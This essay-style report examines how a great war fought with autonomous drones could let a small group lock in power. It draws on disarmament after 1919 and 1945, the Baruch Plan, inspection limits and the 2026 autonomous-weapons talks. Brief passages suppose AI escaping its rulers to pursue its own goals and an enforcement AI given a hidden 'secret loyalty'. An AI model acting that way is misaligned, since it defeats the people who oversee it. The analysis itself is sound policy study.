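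MacAskill considers such events fairly likely in our lifetimes, though he is not confident that they will happen. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that AI will start accelerating research very rapidly within ten years. His forecasts don't account for a great war, which could delay that acceleration or give the winner control of it.

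Stable institutions could also protect freedom. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have secured some of their values for an extremely long time. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the far future needs adapted versions of existing liberal institutions more than radically new ones.

### Where such a regime might still fail

The first danger is a split among the rulers. If five people shared control of an automated force and aging had been ended, none of them could wait for the others to die of old age. Finnveden and colleagues think getting powerful actors to agree is a bigger obstacle to lock-in than cost, but they suggest that rivals could design an AI system to enforce a compromise. Everyone in a small group would have to trust whoever trained that system not to give it a secret loyalty.

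The economist Robin Hanson doubts that machines would keep their values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software is also immortal but consistently "rots". This is a strong objection to any regime that has to keep adapting to rivals and new technology, but a weaker one to a regime that controls the whole world and can stop everything around it from changing. Hanson is skeptical that any power will gain that much control.

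If AI systems did escape their rulers' control, Finnveden and colleagues think the result would more likely be a world ruled by AI with its own goals than freedom for the population. Veitch sees a further danger to authoritarian rulers, because AI that delivers its promised gains will also leave more of their citizens out of work and disaffected. MacAskill expects nearly the opposite in the long run, since a ruler with advanced enough technology could design a population that sincerely supported him. Autonomous weapons alone would not give a ruler that ability, so he would still face the disaffection Veitch describes.

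Several long-lived regimes might also survive side by side. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether they would fight until only the fittest survived, in which case nobody's values would be safe. MacAskill's paper suggests that permanently strong defenses could prevent this, as could treaties that AGI systems enforce on both sides. Neither would be available at first after a war fought with drones.

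The rulers might also change their minds. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious*, a LessWrong post about people who control AI far more capable than humans, argues that they would probably refine their beliefs, because people don't usually prevent themselves from changing their views. MacAskill is less hopeful, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument and because people who seize power are more likely than average to be cruel. Even if the ruler became kinder, that would do little for everyone else if the ruler kept all the weapons.

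Finally, something could go wrong that nobody had thought of. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim their list of four sources is complete. If the missing causes carried a risk of only 0.1 percent a year, the median rule could not exceed 693 years, even if a regime eliminated all the others. Dictators have been bad at seeing danger coming. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make such mistakes much rarer by giving rulers better forecasts, but a ruler who had only autonomous weapons would still rely on frightened people for warnings.

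## Disarmament and international control after a war

The peace terms after a great war can change who holds the surviving weapons. The winners can destroy the losers' weapons, divide them among themselves, set limits by treaty, or hand weapons to a common authority. These choices have very different effects on how concentrated the weapons are. Suppose the winner has 60,000 working drones, and its ally and the loser have 20,000 each.

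| Settlement | Winner | Ally | Loser | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Winner, 60% |
| Destroy the loser's drones | 60,000 | 20,000 | 0 | Winner, 75% |
| Winner and ally split the loser's drones equally | 70,000 | 30,000 | 0 | Winner, 70% |
| Limit everyone to 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Equal, 33% each |
| Hand everything to a common authority | 0 | 0 | 0 | Authority, 100% |

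Disarming only the loser, the option a victor is most likely to want, makes military power more concentrated even though it leaves fewer weapons in the world.

Victors often quarrel over captured weapons. In 1919, while the Allies were still arguing over what to do with the German fleet held at Scapa Flow in Scotland, its German crews sank 52 of the 74 ships. Some British admirals were privately relieved, because sharing out the ships would have strengthened rival navies.

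### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 long-service volunteers and a small navy without submarines. It banned tanks, military aircraft and poison gas, and kept German troops out of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium.

Allied inspectors worked in Germany from 1920 until early 1927 and oversaw the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and over four million rifles. But they relied on German officials to show them around, and they had no powers abroad. German officers secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and German submarine designers kept working through a firm in the Netherlands. The army also trained many of its 100,000 men to do jobs above their rank so that it could expand quickly.

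The limit on the German army's size roughly held until Hitler took power in 1933. He announced conscription and an air force in March 1935. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let the German navy grow to 35 percent of the size of the British navy. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland. France had a much stronger army but would not act without Britain.

The Treaty of Versailles failed because the countries that could have stopped Hitler from rearming Germany chose not to, even after he publicly announced in 1935 that Germany had an air force. Inspectors had missed some German violations in the 1920s, but those gaps did not cause the failure.

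### Germany and Japan after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies occupied all of Germany and Japan, so they could inspect factories without anyone's permission. They abolished the German armed forces. Japan's ministries demobilized about seven million soldiers and sailors under American supervision, and the country's 1947 constitution renounced war and armed forces.

The Allies also tried to limit industries that could support a war. In 1946 they capped German steel production at 5.8 million tons a year, roughly a quarter of the prewar level, but soon raised the cap because Europe needed steel to rebuild. American soldiers cut up Japan's cyclotrons, which were physics research machines, and dumped them in the sea. The US War Department later admitted this was a mistake.

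Complete disarmament did not last long in Japan or West Germany. When the Korean War began in 1950, the American commander in Japan, Douglas MacArthur, told the Japanese government to create a police reserve of 75,000 men, which grew into today's Self-Defense Forces. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and rearmed. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and an agency of its European allies sent inspectors to check.

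Even so, neither country became a military threat to its neighbors again. The occupiers had replaced both governments. The United States then protected Japan and West Germany from the Soviet Union and bought their exports, so the two countries had little to gain from breaking the remaining limits. American troops were still based in both countries eighty years after the war.

These settlements did not limit the occupiers. MacArthur had sweeping powers over Japan and commanded the American forces there, but he went home when President Truman dismissed him in April 1951. His officers would not have followed him in a revolt, whereas a commander in his position after a future great war might have an automated force that obeyed only him.

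### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would have wide access to every country. Violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

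The idea of international ownership came from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee had written that spring. The committee doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a country diverting material to weapons if it was allowed to run its own uranium plants for peaceful purposes. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

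The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. It proposed to ban atomic weapons first and destroy all existing ones within three months, leaving detailed controls for later. It also refused to give up its veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN.

Each side's plan exposed the other to cheating. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own, as it was trying to do. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

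Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. But even a sincere offer would have had the same problem, because one side had to disarm or open up first.

| Attempt | Who inspected | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 | Allied officers, for seven years | Limits mostly held until 1933, then collapsed | Nobody would enforce them |
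| Germany and Japan, 1945 | Occupying armies | Both rearmed within about ten years, as American allies | Lasting protection and trade made the remaining limits acceptable |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority, on paper | Never started | Neither side would take the first risk |

### What inspectors could count

Autonomous weapons would be harder to inspect than battleships or bombs. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the SS-20 and SS-25, Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads.

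No similar instrument can show that a drone will never choose its own target. A piloted drone and an autonomous one may have the same body, camera and chip, and a technician can change the software after an inspector has checked it. If 200 technicians each reloaded 50 drones a day, they could convert 500,000 in 50 days, and a wireless update might convert them overnight.

Reading the software would not settle the matter either. Researchers are trying to use an AI model's internal computations to work out what it has learned, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. An inspected state would also be reluctant to show a rival how its weapons recognize targets.

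Small drones are easy to hide. If each one fits in a box of 30 by 30 by 10 centimeters, 10,000 of them take up 90 cubic meters, less than two large shipping containers can hold. Suppose a state hides drones in 10 of its 1,000 warehouses and inspectors visit 100 at random. The inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one stock. If the state puts all the drones in a single warehouse, the chance falls to 10 percent. Satellite pictures or an informer could improve these odds a lot.

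| Item | What inspectors could count | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Warships, jets and tanks without crews | Most of them, partly by satellite | Whether the software lets them fire by themselves |
| Advanced chips | Output of the few plants that make them | Chips sold earlier, and the ordinary phone chips that simple drones need |
| Large data centers | Buildings and their power use | Small models that run on the drone itself |
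| Large drone factories | Workers, deliveries and finished drones | A quick switch from farm drones to armed ones |
| Workshops and small stocks | Very little without informers | Most of them |
| Copies of software | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

Limits on where models may run might work better for the largest models than for small ones, because a model that only has to recognize a truck doesn't need a data center. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon keeps its models in data centers, and the company argued that this would prevent anyone from building them directly into weapons.

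A treaty could instead limit things that are easier to see than software. It might allow armed drones only if they had no computer powerful enough to choose a target, though this would also rule out useful features such as navigating without a satellite signal. Or it could require a trained pilot for every few drones, in which case a state with 100,000 armed drones and only 2,000 pilots would be suspected of a violation.

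Factories are a harder problem because survivors need their products. Motors, batteries and chips go into pumps, ambulances and tractors as well as weapons. The Allies could not restrict German steel production for long, and a ban on electric motors would probably fail even sooner.

Hidden weapons matter more when everyone else is allowed to keep fewer. If a treaty banned all armed drones, a ruler with 10,000 hidden in two containers might be the strongest person in the region. If two rivals could each keep 100,000, hiding 10,000 more would give one of them an advantage of only 10 percent. For weapons that are easy to hide, low, equal limits therefore seem safer than a complete ban. A hidden stock would also shrink over the years unless its owner had a hidden workshop.

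### The talks of 2026

Governments are far from agreeing on any such limits. They discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

New rules had wide support before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 163 countries voted on October 29 for a UN resolution on the subject. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft treaty by 2028.

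The United States wanted five years of talks toward a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States argued that the existing laws of war were enough, but the Red Cross disagreed.

The conference ran past its deadline into the morning of Saturday, November 21. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. The text began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, supporters were offering to "negotiate" an instrument with no settled legal status. Russia still objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions was gone.

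Government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Campaigners count 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might view it less favorably. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

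A weaker agreement also lost support that year. In February, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 signed its non-binding declaration on the day. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The Dutch defense minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear that their rivals won't accept them. The United States and China opted out, and Hiebert notes that Russia and Israel did not sign either.

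Endorsements later rose to 45, according to the list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), compared with more than 60 countries for the text from the previous summit, in 2024. Neither the United States nor China supported the new declaration, a first among the three summit texts, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The declaration also left out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands.

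The United States and China sounded closer to agreement in November, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement Bessent described in any written statement from the talks.

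*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how the agreement would work. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) suggests that a formal treaty is unlikely to follow soon.

Even a strict promise of human control would do little to prevent rule by a small group, because any human would count, including a dictator who personally orders every attack. Suppose a treaty required a person to approve each target, and each operator could properly review ten an hour. In an eight-hour day, 125 operators could approve 10,000 attacks, and a ruler could probably find 125 loyal people. A limit on how many weapons one person may direct would help much more, but governments in Geneva were not debating that.

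Some leaders may want to automate their armed forces so that they depend less on their generals, which is also what makes automation dangerous. Hiebert cites researchers at Georgetown University who think China's armed forces are pursuing AI partly because political leaders distrust their own officers. Xi has purged more than half of the top officers since 2022. Leaders with this motive have a strong reason to refuse limits on military machines.

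Major powers can also refuse to join a treaty. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* notes that the United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. It recommends informal norms and agreements between rivals instead. These could prevent accidents and might give states some practice at sharing information, but a ruler trying to entrench himself would have no reason to respect them.

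### An authority that someone could capture

If governments agreed on limits after a great war and created an authority to enforce them, the authority would need more force than any state it had to disarm. An authority strong enough to defeat every state would give that power to anyone who took it over. This is the guardianship dilemma on a world scale. Heinlein's character Clyde Manning becomes dictator through a patrol meant to prevent atomic war.

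Governments faced this problem in 1947, when they tried to create the armed force for the Security Council provided for in the UN Charter. The Soviet Union wanted the five permanent members to contribute equal forces, because it feared that most of the aircraft and ships would otherwise be American or British. The five never agreed, and the force was never created.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report accepted that a few international guards could not stop a country from seizing a uranium plant on its territory. As a partial answer, it proposed spreading the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized its plants, the others would still have theirs.

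An authority with autonomous weapons could divide control in a similar way. Seven governments might each host a seventh of the force and inspect the other six shares. Engineers could also build the weapons so that they couldn't leave their bases until enough of the governments had signed the order, much as they could require several officials' approval inside one state.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose each government has a 10 percent chance of being taken over by people who want to misuse the force and an 80 percent chance of agreeing to act against a real violator.

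| Signatures needed | Chance that the plotters hold enough votes | Chance that the force acts against a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of seven | 52% | Almost 100% |
| Four of seven | 0.3% | 97% |
| All seven | Practically none | 21% |

Requiring everyone's agreement makes capture almost impossible but usually leaves the force useless, which is close to what happened under the consensus rule in Geneva. In this example, requiring only a majority keeps the force usable and still makes it hard to capture. But the example assumes that the seven governments decide independently. If four of them depended on the victor for food and electricity, the victor could control the force without capturing anything.

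Divided control also delays a response. If a hidden factory makes 20,000 drones a month and the governments take three months to agree, the violator gains 60,000 drones before they act. Against a surprise attack, even a day could be too long. France faced a simpler version of this problem in 1936, when it waited for Britain and only two governments had to agree.

Separating inspection from force could save time. Unarmed inspectors could visit a suspicious site within hours, and only an attack on the site would need a vote. Someone who took control of the inspectorate would gain secrets and could hide violations, but would not gain an army. The governments would still have to trust each other to act once the inspectors had found a violation.

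States could also police one another without a common authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rivals would sabotage any state that tried to gain sole dominance through AI. There would be no central force to capture. But the arrangement requires several states that can reach one another's data centers, and a one-sided great war would leave only one such state. The arrangement could also start another war if a state mistook ordinary research for a bid for dominance.

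None of these arrangements would necessarily protect people from their own rulers. A government could obey every limit and still put its 20,000 permitted drones under one man's command and use them against its own citizens. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check who could command the drones as well as how many there were, and most governments would resist this even more than a search of their depots.

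A victor would also have to want such a settlement. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to share control, partly because its leaders expected the monopoly to end. A ruler who relied on his weapons to stay in power at home would find it much harder to give them up. The best time to bargain is probably before the fighting ends, when the future victor still needs its allies and they still have forces of their own.
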